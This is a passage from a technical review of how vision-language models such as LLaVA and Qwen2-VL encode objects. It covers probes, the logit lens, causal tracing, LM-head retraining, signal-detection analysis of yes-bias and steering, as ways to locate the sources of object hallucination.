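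The order of the image tokens hardly matters for naming an object. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the object slightly more often (62.4%), while its accuracy in drawing a box around the object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. Mean pooling also ignores token order, but a presence probe loses little information as a result.

Neither study shows where a hallucination arises. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used only pairs in which the model identified the object in the original and did not report it in the edited copy. Their results therefore describe how evidence moves when the model succeeds. When LLaVA reports a dog that is hidden by a black patch, the fault could lie at the same layers or elsewhere. Running the patching experiment on the 34 covered dogs that LLaVA reported,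 and comparing them with the covered dogs it correctly rejected, would begin to show where the fault lies.

### Probes at the final token

Yu and Lee changed the question at test time for their dog-breed probes on the last token. From the resulting drops in accuracy, they divide LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model into four stages:

- In layers 1 to 4, the last token already holds some visual information, and changes to the question have little effect.
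- In layers 5 to 11, small changes of wording lower the probe's accuracy, which they take as a sign that the model is combining the question with the image.
- In layers 12 to 15, the vector depends on what the question means.
- From layer 16 on, it depends increasingly on the form of the answer.

Replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, but the drop disappeared in the deeper layers, so the model's activations at layer 13 must still have contained information about the breed. Replacing "animal" with "plane", which changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", also lowered accuracy, and it stayed low in the deeper layers.

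In a third change, Yu and Lee kept the question about animals but asked for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no", which separates the question's meaning from the answer's form. Accuracy rose between layers 12 and 15 and then declined, although the photographs and the correct answers were the same.

In late layers, the final token's vector contains the model's upcoming answer, which predicts object presence well because the model is usually right. If LLaVA answers 90% of the training photographs correctly, a presence probe on that token can score 90% by detecting the answer alone, and it will then be wrong on exactly the photographs that LLaVA gets wrong. Yu and Lee's probes avoid this because the answer to their training question was "yes" for every breed.

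The layers at which each stage occurs also depend on the language model. LLaVA-NeXT with LLaMA-3 showed the same stages as LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2-VL, which uses a different language model, showed them in the same order, but the first stage covered fewer layers and the reasoning stage in the middle covered more. A probe at layer 16 can therefore fall in different stages in different models.

### Image-token curves for other properties

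Several studies have traced other visual properties through the image tokens, and the curves have different shapes.

Rajaram and colleagues trained linear probes on LLaVA-NeXT's averaged image tokens to identify an image's main class from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probes' performance was fairly stable across the language model's layers and on a par with that of classifiers trained on well-known image encoders.

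To see whether such directions affect the output, they subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for another and added the difference to the image tokens. Adding a "pizza" direction to a photograph of hay bales made the model describe a picnic but keep the outdoor setting. Directions built from the LM head's vectors for the class names worked no better than random vectors.

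That failure matters for methods that read image tokens through the LM head. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, used this method, the logit lens, to follow parts of objects, such as a cat's ear, through LLaVA-1.5 and two similar models. They had 567 images with 2,840 labelled parts. At each patch showing the part, they found the rank of its name among all the words in the vocabulary $V$ and converted it into a score:

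$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log|V|}$$

The score is the best over the patches, on a logarithmic scale from 1 for first place in the 32,064-entry vocabulary to 0 for last place. It averaged about 0.8 or more, and 0.8 corresponds to roughly eighth place.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this score rose steeply over about the first 60% of the layers. Some of that rise may not reflect visual information, because vectors in later layers are closer to the form that the LM head was built to read. In all three models, the score then dipped in the last two or three layers, and it recovered in the final layer only in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A dip like this is a reason not to represent the end of the model by layer 32 alone, as the image-token probe for dogs does.

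Takishita and colleagues then blocked attention between the patches of a part and the rest of the image. Blocking it only in the language model lowered the score slightly, so the encoder had already added most of the necessary context to those patches. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model lowered the score sharply. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the score mostly recovered within the language model.

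The language model can use other image tokens to rebuild context that the encoder did not supply. This is one way a low presence score at the projector can rise again in the language-model layers.

The rise is even clearer for position. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear probes on 50,000 ImageNet images to predict the row and column of each image token. Position was easy to read in the encoder's early layers, but it had largely vanished by the last ones and was still hard to read at the start of the language model. Accuracy then rose quickly and peaked around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 13 in the 13B version and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B.

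This rise can be explained by the fixed order in which image tokens enter the language model. The model can compute a token's row and column from its place in the sequence, helped by signals the projector preserves at the corners of the image. It has no such separate source for whether the photograph contains a dog. If a presence probe improves inside the language model, the evidence must have come through the projector, unless the probe is reading a prediction the model made from the question.

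### What the text tokens can read

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, looked at the values of image tokens. In attention, a token's key helps determine how much weight the token gets, and its value is the content passed on. The values are therefore closer to what the text tokens receive than the full vectors that most probes read.

In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the values' performance on segmentation tasks, such as separating an object from its background, improved up to layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Their performance on matching corresponding points between two images improved sharply in layers 7 to 10 and then declined steadily. The best values did better than the projector's output on every task, scoring 26.2 against 24.2 on foreground segmentation, for example. These are the best results over all heads and layers, so part of the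 advantage comes from having many values to choose from.

The decline after layer 15 fits the idea that the text tokens hold the image information needed for the answer by then. But text tokens continue to attend to the image afterwards, at least in this model. Liu, Kamath and colleagues found image keys that were nearly the same for every photograph and stopped the text tokens from attending to them in the last ten layers. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's POPE score from 78.1 to 81.2, so late attention to these image tokens had been making its answers about object presence slightly worse. The coherence ratings that Rajaram and colleagues used on LLaVA-NeXT would probably not have detected such a small change.

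### Chart coordinates

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* reports the clearest published drop in probe performance between an encoder and a language model. The study used linear probes to predict the coordinates of a named data point, such as a red square, in a scatter plot. Each layer had 16 probes, one for each combination of shape and colour, with 1,200 training images and 400 test images. The test images used coordinate combinations absent from training, so memorising positions would not help.

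| Model | Encoder probe (%) | Probes on the language model's layers | The model's own accuracy on all basic chart tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 100 | rise gradually but stay below the encoder | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 100 | drop sharply and do not recover | 55.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | 100 | stay fairly high throughout | 69.3 |

Probe accuracy rises in LLaMA-3.2 because its language model takes no image tokens as input, and some of its layers attend directly to the encoder's output instead. The probes therefore start from text tokens without any visual information, and accuracy jumps after the first layer that attends to the image. Probes on LLaVA's mean-pooled image tokens do not show this movement of information from image to text.

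LLaVA-OneVision's drop looks more like a real bottleneck, because the model also did badly at listing the points' coordinates, getting at most 60% right and about 20% in crowded plots. InternVL3, whose probes stayed accurate, listed coordinates almost perfectly. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates in text, LLaVA-OneVision and LLaMA-3.2 improved substantially on most of the basic tasks, so the later arithmetic was not the main obstacle.

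The comparison covers only three models, which differ in encoder, language model and training data. Coordinates are also harder to probe for than presence. A coordinate probe must recover the precise location of one point among as many as 16, whereas a presence probe needs only a yes-or-no signal that many tokens may share.

Overfitting may also have contributed to LLaVA-OneVision's drop, because its language model's vectors have 3,584 numbers, about three for every training plot. InternVL3's probes were trained on the same number of plots and stayed accurate, which suggests that overfitting isn't the whole explanation.

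## Comparing the probe with the model's own answer

In the dog experiment, Li, Zhou and colleagues attributed the 14-point gap between the probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B's deepest image tokens and the model's own answers to the LM head. But the probe and the model's answer also differ in threshold, weights and input tokens, and any of these differences could produce the gap.

### The answer is also a linear readout

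Let $h$ be the final token's vector after the last layer, and let $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ be the LM head's weights for the two words. The model prefers "Yes" when

$$s = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h > 0$$

A linear probe on the same vector predicts "present" when $w \cdot h + b > 0$, where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled photographs. The LM head uses one set of weights for every word and every question, and its threshold for "yes" is always zero.

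A model can therefore rank photographs perfectly and still answer badly. Suppose four photographs with a fork get yes-minus-no scores of 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2, and four without a fork get 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The model says "yes" to the seven with scores above 0, so it is right on five of the eight. With a threshold of 1 it would be right on all eight. The AUC (AUROC) doesn't depend on the threshold, and here it is 1. Comparing the probe's AUC with that of the yes-minus-no score shows whether the model ranks the photographs worse than the probe does or only has a badly placed threshold.

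Two intermediate readouts divide the gap into smaller parts. The first and last accuracies in this table come from the earlier four-point curve, and the others are invented.

| Readout | Accuracy (%) | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 75 | |
| Yes-minus-no score, threshold chosen on validation photographs | 84 | The threshold |
| New linear probe on the final token, layer 32 | 86 | The weights |
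| Linear probe on the mean image token, layer 32 | 90 | The tokens |

Here, nine of the 15 points come from the threshold, four from evidence that is readable at the image tokens but not at the final token, and two from the LM head's weights. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared only the first and last rows, so their gap could come from any mix of these three sources. They also tested only on covered dogs, so the AUC can't be computed.

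### POPEv2 before and after retraining the LM head

POPEv2 contains both classes, so it allows a rough version of this analysis.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on it before and after retraining only the LM head, about 2% of the parameters, with a method they call Obliviate. They had the model write captions for images from its own training data and collected the parts of sentences that mentioned absent objects. Training lowered the probability of those parts, while a standard loss on correct text kept the model's language intact. For LLaVA-1.5 they used 12,000 captions and 36,000 visual reasoning samples.

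They report a true-negative rate (the share of masked photographs that get a "no") of 84.2% after retraining. They don't report the recall (the share of originals that get a "yes"), but it can be calculated from their other numbers. The model answered "yes" to 48.9% of the 1,000 questions, or 489. Of these, 79 were about masked photographs and the other 410 were about originals, so the recall was 410 out of 500, or 82.0%. These counts also give the published F1 of 82.91.

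| LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPEv2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Originals answered "yes" | 477 of 500 (95.4%) | 410 of 500 (82.0%) |
| Masked photographs answered "no" | 245 of 500 (49.0%) | 421 of 500 (84.2%) |
| Accuracy | 72.2% | 83.1% |

The model now rejects 176 more masked objects and misses 67 more real ones. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate what observers can perceive from their willingness to say "yes", gives a way to weigh the two. Its sensitivity measure $d'$ is the gap $d$ from the calculation for CLIP's forced choices, here between the scores of the original and the masked photographs. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance,

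$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{true-negative rate})$$

Before retraining this gives 1.685 − 0.025 = 1.66, and afterwards 0.915 + 1.003 = 1.92. The corresponding AUCs are about 0.88 and 0.91.

The threshold moved much further, from −0.03 to 1.00 standard deviations relative to the mean score of the masked photographs. The best position is halfway between the means, at 0.83 before and 0.96 after. The original model's threshold was almost exactly at the mean score of the masked photographs, so the model answered "yes" for half of them.

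Moving only the original model's threshold, to its best position, would raise accuracy to $\Phi(0.83) \approx 79.7\%$. This is a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 10.9 points for Obliviate.

Even the smaller gain in sensitivity is uncertain. If the two runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 0.26 would be about −0.03 to 0.54, but it is probably narrower because both runs were tested on the same photographs. The equal-variance assumption matters more. If the scores of the originals varied 1.33 times as much as those of the masked photographs, the same two score distributions would produce both results, and retraining would only have moved the threshold.

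The same calculation works for the other models that Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained.

| Model | "Yes" answers before (%) | "Yes" answers after (%) | $d'$ before | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.2 | 48.9 | 1.66 | 1.92 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 71.7 | 53.2 | 1.61 | 1.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 63.3 | 52.9 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 64.3 | 60.6 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 47.1 | 50.3 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
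| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.2 | 50.9 | 2.54 | 2.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.2 | 47.3 | 1.97 | 2.34 |

The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions, and retraining brought the share of "yes" answers to within about three percentage points of 50% in six of the seven models. The standard error of each difference in sensitivity is roughly 0.15, so only the gain for Qwen2-VL-72B is clearly larger than noise. Qwen2-VL-2B had almost no yes-bias before retraining, and retraining barely helped it on this benchmark.

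### Does the bias lie in the LM head?

Retraining the LM head reduced the bias, but this doesn't show that the bias came from there. Suppose the final-token vectors for yes-or-no questions all share a common part $m$, so that $h = m + r$, where $r$ depends on the photograph. Writing $w$ for $u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}$, the score is

$$s = w \cdot m + w \cdot r$$

The first term is the same for every photograph, so it shifts the threshold. A new $w$ can correct this shift, but so can changing any earlier layer in a way that alters $m$. Because the LM head comes last, it can be adjusted to cancel a constant bias toward "yes" from any layer.

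Li, Zhou and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence. For a photograph of a person, a bed and a remote control, they averaged the LM head's scores for objects that weren't there. "TV" and "laptop", which often appear with remote controls, scored higher than other absent objects. But each score is the product of the LM head's weights and the vector that enters it, so an earlier layer could have added the association between remote controls and televisions to that vector.

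Some of their results do favour the LM head. Obliviate also reduced invented objects in free descriptions, which don't involve a choice between "yes" and "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 25.1% to 18.3%, while a separate rating of how informative its answers were barely changed (2.19 and 2.20). Obliviate was trained on captions rather than questions like those in POPEv2, so it wasn't simply fitted to the benchmark's balance of answers. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, retraining only the LM head raised the F1 on POPEv2 from 81.91 to 83.38, while training all the weights lowered it to 80.44. They suggest that unlearning across all layers disrupts the model's generation patterns. These results support intervening at the LM head, but they don't establish that the fault lies there.

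To test how much of Obliviate's gain requires new weights, a researcher could add a constant to the "No" score, choose its value on validation photographs, and compare the result with Obliviate's. On the equal-variance estimate, LLaVA-1.5-7B would reach about 80% this way, and only the remaining three points would need new weights.

### "Yes" to a lamp in every photograph

An informal experiment posted online in July 2026 found a much stronger bias in the same model. When asked about a lamp, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for all 39 photographs without one and for every photograph with one, so its accuracy was 50%.

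The experiment then asked about the same photographs as a choice, such as "a lamp or a dog?", with the objects named in both orders. The model chose the right object in 75 of 78 cases. This score corresponds to a sensitivity of about 2.5 under the formula used for CLIP's forced choices. If the model's yes-or-no scores separated present from absent objects equally well, a well-placed threshold would make about 89% of its yes-or-no answers correct. But the separation may be worse, because in a choice the model can pick a dog that dominates the photograph without using any evidence about the lamp.

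The experiment also read the image tokens with the Jacobian lens, a method from the AI company Anthropic that estimates how a small change to a layer's activations affects the probability of each word in the model's later output, averaged over many inputs. Out of about 32,000 vocabulary entries, the median rank was 16 for the names of objects in the photograph, 111 for the absent lamp that the question mentioned, and 430 for absent objects that it didn't mention. The ordinary logit lens gave a similar separation. The question came before the image, so it could affect the image tokens despite causal masking, which probably explains why mentioning a lamp made "lamp" more readable. Median ranks don't show how often individual photographs could be classified correctly.

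At the final token, the lean toward "yes" was flat in the early layers, began to rise at about layer 13 and peaked near layer 20. The curves for present and absent objects were almost the same. If the bias came only from the LM head's weights, it would have no reason to build up in the middle layers, so this is some evidence against the account of Li, Zhou and colleagues.

Thirty-nine photographs from 13 categories are a small sample, and a 100% rate is not typical of this model. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 51% of the masked objects in POPEv2, and to roughly one in nine of POPE's random absent objects when Tan and colleagues tested it. The unusual order of question and image may have caused part of the difference.

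### Evidence that the model encodes but doesn't use

Veikherman and colleagues tried to count how many errors occur even though the model's activations contain the right evidence. They distinguish visual-representation failures, in which the activations lack the evidence for the correct answer, from visual-utilization failures, in which the evidence is there but the model doesn't use it successfully.

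The questions ask for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, with a list of options. For each wrong answer, one probe checks whether the object is detectable in its marked region, and another checks the same region for the correct value, such as "red". If both succeed, the error counts as unused evidence. On ordinary test questions, the combined probe had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

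A probe this good still makes mistakes, so they derived bounds from two edited copies of each photograph. One copy weakens the evidence by adding noise to the object, and the other strengthens it by blurring everything else. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with unused evidence. Let $D$, $D_-$ and $D_+$ be the shares of errors in which the probe detects the evidence in the original, the noisy copy and the emphasised copy. Then

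$$1 - \frac{1 - D}{1 - D_-} \le \mu \le \frac{D}{D_+}$$

Suppose the probe detects the evidence in 80% of errors, in 30% after adding noise, and in 90% after blurring the background. The lower bound is 1 − 0.20/0.70 ≈ 71%, and the upper bound is 0.80/0.90 ≈ 89%.

The probe finds nothing in 20% of the errors, either because they contain no evidence or because it missed the evidence. The theorem assumes that the probe finds nothing in at least 70% of the errors without evidence, as it does for the noisy copies. Errors without evidence can therefore make up at most 0.20/0.70 ≈ 29% of all errors, since a larger share would by itself produce more than 20% non-detections. This gives a lower bound of 71% on $\mu$, the share of errors that contain evidence.

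On Veikherman and colleagues' real data, the estimates are 84.4% for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. They conclude that models fail mainly at using visual information rather than at encoding it.

This assumption, called probe dominance, is hard to check because nobody can observe which errors lack evidence. It could fail if noise confuses the probe more than missing evidence does. For example, if a model's activations contain nothing about a banana's colour, a probe might still "detect" yellow because bananas are usually yellow. The published figures imply that the probe found nothing in about 69% of LLaVA's noisy copies and 77% of Qwen's. If it found nothing in only half of the errors that lack evidence, the lower bounds would drop to about 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen, and the conclusion would hold only for LLaVA.

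The attribute probe can also detect the correct value when the evidence for a wrong one is stronger. It is based on the share of competing values that rank below the correct one at the object's tokens. If "red" ranks second to "orange" among 11 colours, it is still ahead of nine of its ten competitors, and the probe may count it as detected. If the model then answers "orange", the error is at least partly a failure of representation. The labels are also somewhat noisy because the researchers merged 61 colour names into 11. A beige sofa counts as white and an off-white one as gray, so some of the recorded errors are probably reasonable answers.

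The percentages don't apply directly to object hallucination, because every question was about an object in the photograph, with a marked region where the evidence should be. If the question is about a fork that isn't there, there is no region to mark, and the evidence for "no" is that none of the 576 patches shows one. Veikherman and colleagues expect the method to extend to other questions, but a version for absent objects would need a different object probe, since theirs learned to tell an object's region from the rest of the photograph.

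### Removing the object's tokens

Removing the tokens where a probe finds evidence of an object shows whether the model's answer depends on them. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) did this for LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. At the projector's output, they replaced the vectors for an object with an average vector computed from 50,000 ImageNet images. The objects covered about 2% to 4% of the image. They then asked the model whether the object was there and, separately, had it describe the image.

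| Vectors replaced | Average number | "Yes" became "no" (%) | Object vanished from the description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Those and their neighbours | 33.4 | 51.3 | 71.8 |
| Those and the next ring | 60 | 64.1 | 76.9 |
| The 40 most influential by a gradient method | 40 | 35.9 | 48.7 |
| 40 at random | 40 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The random baseline shows that unusual inputs alone don't explain the damage. The large difference between the first and second rows shows that the encoder spreads evidence of an object to the patches around it. This helps a mean-pooled probe, because having evidence on 33 patches instead of 13 raises the signal-to-noise factor $k/\sqrt{576}$ from about 0.5 to 1.4.

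The description was more sensitive than the yes-or-no answer in every row where evidence for the object was removed. With the object and its neighbours gone, the model dropped the object from 72% of its descriptions but still answered "yes" when asked about it in 49% of cases. A threshold that favours "yes" would produce this difference.

The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for the object and gradient rows call for caution. They are all whole multiples of 1/39, so they probably come from about 39 photographs, although the filters left 4,318. The interval around 51% would then run from 36% to 66%. The result was clearer for LLaVA-Phi, a related model. Removing the object and its neighbours changed 86.5% of its answers, while removing 40 random vectors changed none.

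Neo and colleagues also kept only photographs in which the model identified the object in the original image but not when noise covered it. This was a sensible way to exclude cases where the model guesses from context, but hallucinations are often such cases. The experiment shows that correct answers about small objects depend on nearby tokens, but it can't show what an answer depends on when the model reports an object that isn't there.

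In another test, on 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", they blocked the final token from attending directly to the object's tokens and their neighbours. With this attention blocked in every layer, the model kept 67% of its original performance. The final token must therefore get much of its evidence in other ways, most likely through the question's tokens, as Zhang and colleagues found for most types of question.

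### Restoring activations in a noisy run

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction, by damaging the whole input and repairing one part of the computation. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, took 500 COCO photographs and asked about objects that were in them. They ran the model on the clean photograph, then on a copy covered in noise, then on the noisy copy again with one component's activations restored from the clean run. The measure is

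$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "yes". If noise lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 and restoring one attention output brings it back to 0.6, the recovery rate is 0.5.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, restoring the final token's attention output in the middle layers had a strong effect. The final token's attention to the object's image tokens and to its name in the question rose sharply near layer 15. These results agree well with the knockout experiments. A high recovery rate also shows that the later layers respond to the restored activations, whereas a probe on the final token at layer 16 might succeed because of a signal that those layers don't use.

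However, every object in this experiment was present, so a component that makes the model say "yes" to any clear photograph would also score well. Asking about absent objects would identify such a component, because restoring activations that carry information about the object should then make "yes" less likely. The high recovery rates for the final token's whole vector in the last layers are also uninformative. The LM head takes only that vector as input, so restoring it after layer 32 necessarily restores the clean answer.

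Li, Ye and colleagues used the results to build a correction that adds the attention and MLP outputs of influential middle layers to later layers. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy from 83.29% to 89.76% on random negatives and from 78.96% to 85.17% on adversarial ones. The improvement was more mixed when error rates were recalculated from accuracy and F1. With random negatives, the share of present objects the model missed fell from about 27% to 14%, but it still said "yes" to about 6% of the absent ones. With adversarial negatives, false "yes" answers fell from about 15% to 9%.

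Sensitivity rose in both cases, from about 2.1 to 2.6 and from 1.7 to 2.2, so the correction did more than shift the threshold. Some of the gain may still come from sampling, since the starting scores are identical to *NoLan*'s sampled baseline. If the correction makes the model's probabilities more extreme, sampling will flip fewer answers even if the ranking of photographs hasn't improved.

### Raising attention to the object

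Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether the model can use the evidence that their probe detects. In every layer, they added a constant to the attention scores between the question's tokens and the image tokens in the object's region, which multiplied the relative weight of those image tokens by about 7.4. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected the evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong.

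Raising attention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those where it had not, and this difference supports the probe. But three quarters of the errors with detected evidence stayed wrong, so either they had a cause other than too little attention or the probe detected evidence too readily. Raising attention adds no information to the image tokens, so the 12% means that either the probe missed some evidence or a disturbed model sometimes chooses the right option by luck.

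This intervention requires the object's location, so it doesn't carry over to hallucinated objects. *Same Attention, Different Truths* measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention as it described 500 COCO photographs. In layers 20 to 27, the model attended to the image about as strongly when it named a hallucinated object as when it named a real one. Masking the patches that received the most attention removed roughly two thirds of the hallucinations. These typically came from ambiguous regions, such as a blurry round shape that the model called a bowl, and more attention to such a region could strengthen the error. The remaining third persisted while the attention moved elsewhere, which suggests that they came from the context.

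### Steering along the probe's direction

The interventions so far don't use the probe's weights. Steering does. It adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations at some layer and records how the answer changes:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If the later layers use the same direction as the probe, a positive $\alpha$ on a fork probe should push the answer toward "yes" and a negative one toward "no". *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) added and subtracted probe weights in models that describe driving scenes, and the descriptions changed as expected.

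Results for hallucination are weaker. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* steered the model along a direction from a probe trained to detect hallucination. Steering in the direction that should reduce hallucination lowered the rate, but by less than scaling down individual components of the model did. Strong steering in the opposite direction raised the rate to 3.7 times the baseline. Strong steering in the helpful direction pushed the model too far toward answering "no". The paper's explanation is that the probe captures only one of several directions that carry the hallucination signal. The excess of "no" answers also suggests that part of the effect is a shift in the model's threshold for answering "yes", which would lower the hallucination rate without making the model better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones.

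Another reason to expect partial effects is that the best direction for reading a signal is usually not the direction in which the signal moves the activations. Suppose one coordinate contains the fork signal plus some noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But a real fork moves the activations by (1, 0), so steering along (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, which a real fork would not. To imitate a fork, a researcher should add the difference between the average activations with and without one, as Rajaram and colleagues did for ImageNet classes.

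A steering test also has to separate a change in evidence from a general push toward "yes". *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) does this with coloured shapes. The first image contains objects A and C but not B, and in the second image B replaces A. The researchers check that the model answers correctly about all three objects in both images, then steer it on the first image and ask again. Steering succeeds only if the model now says that B is present, A is absent and C is still present. A shift in the threshold for answering "yes" can't produce that pattern, because it would move all three answers in the same direction.
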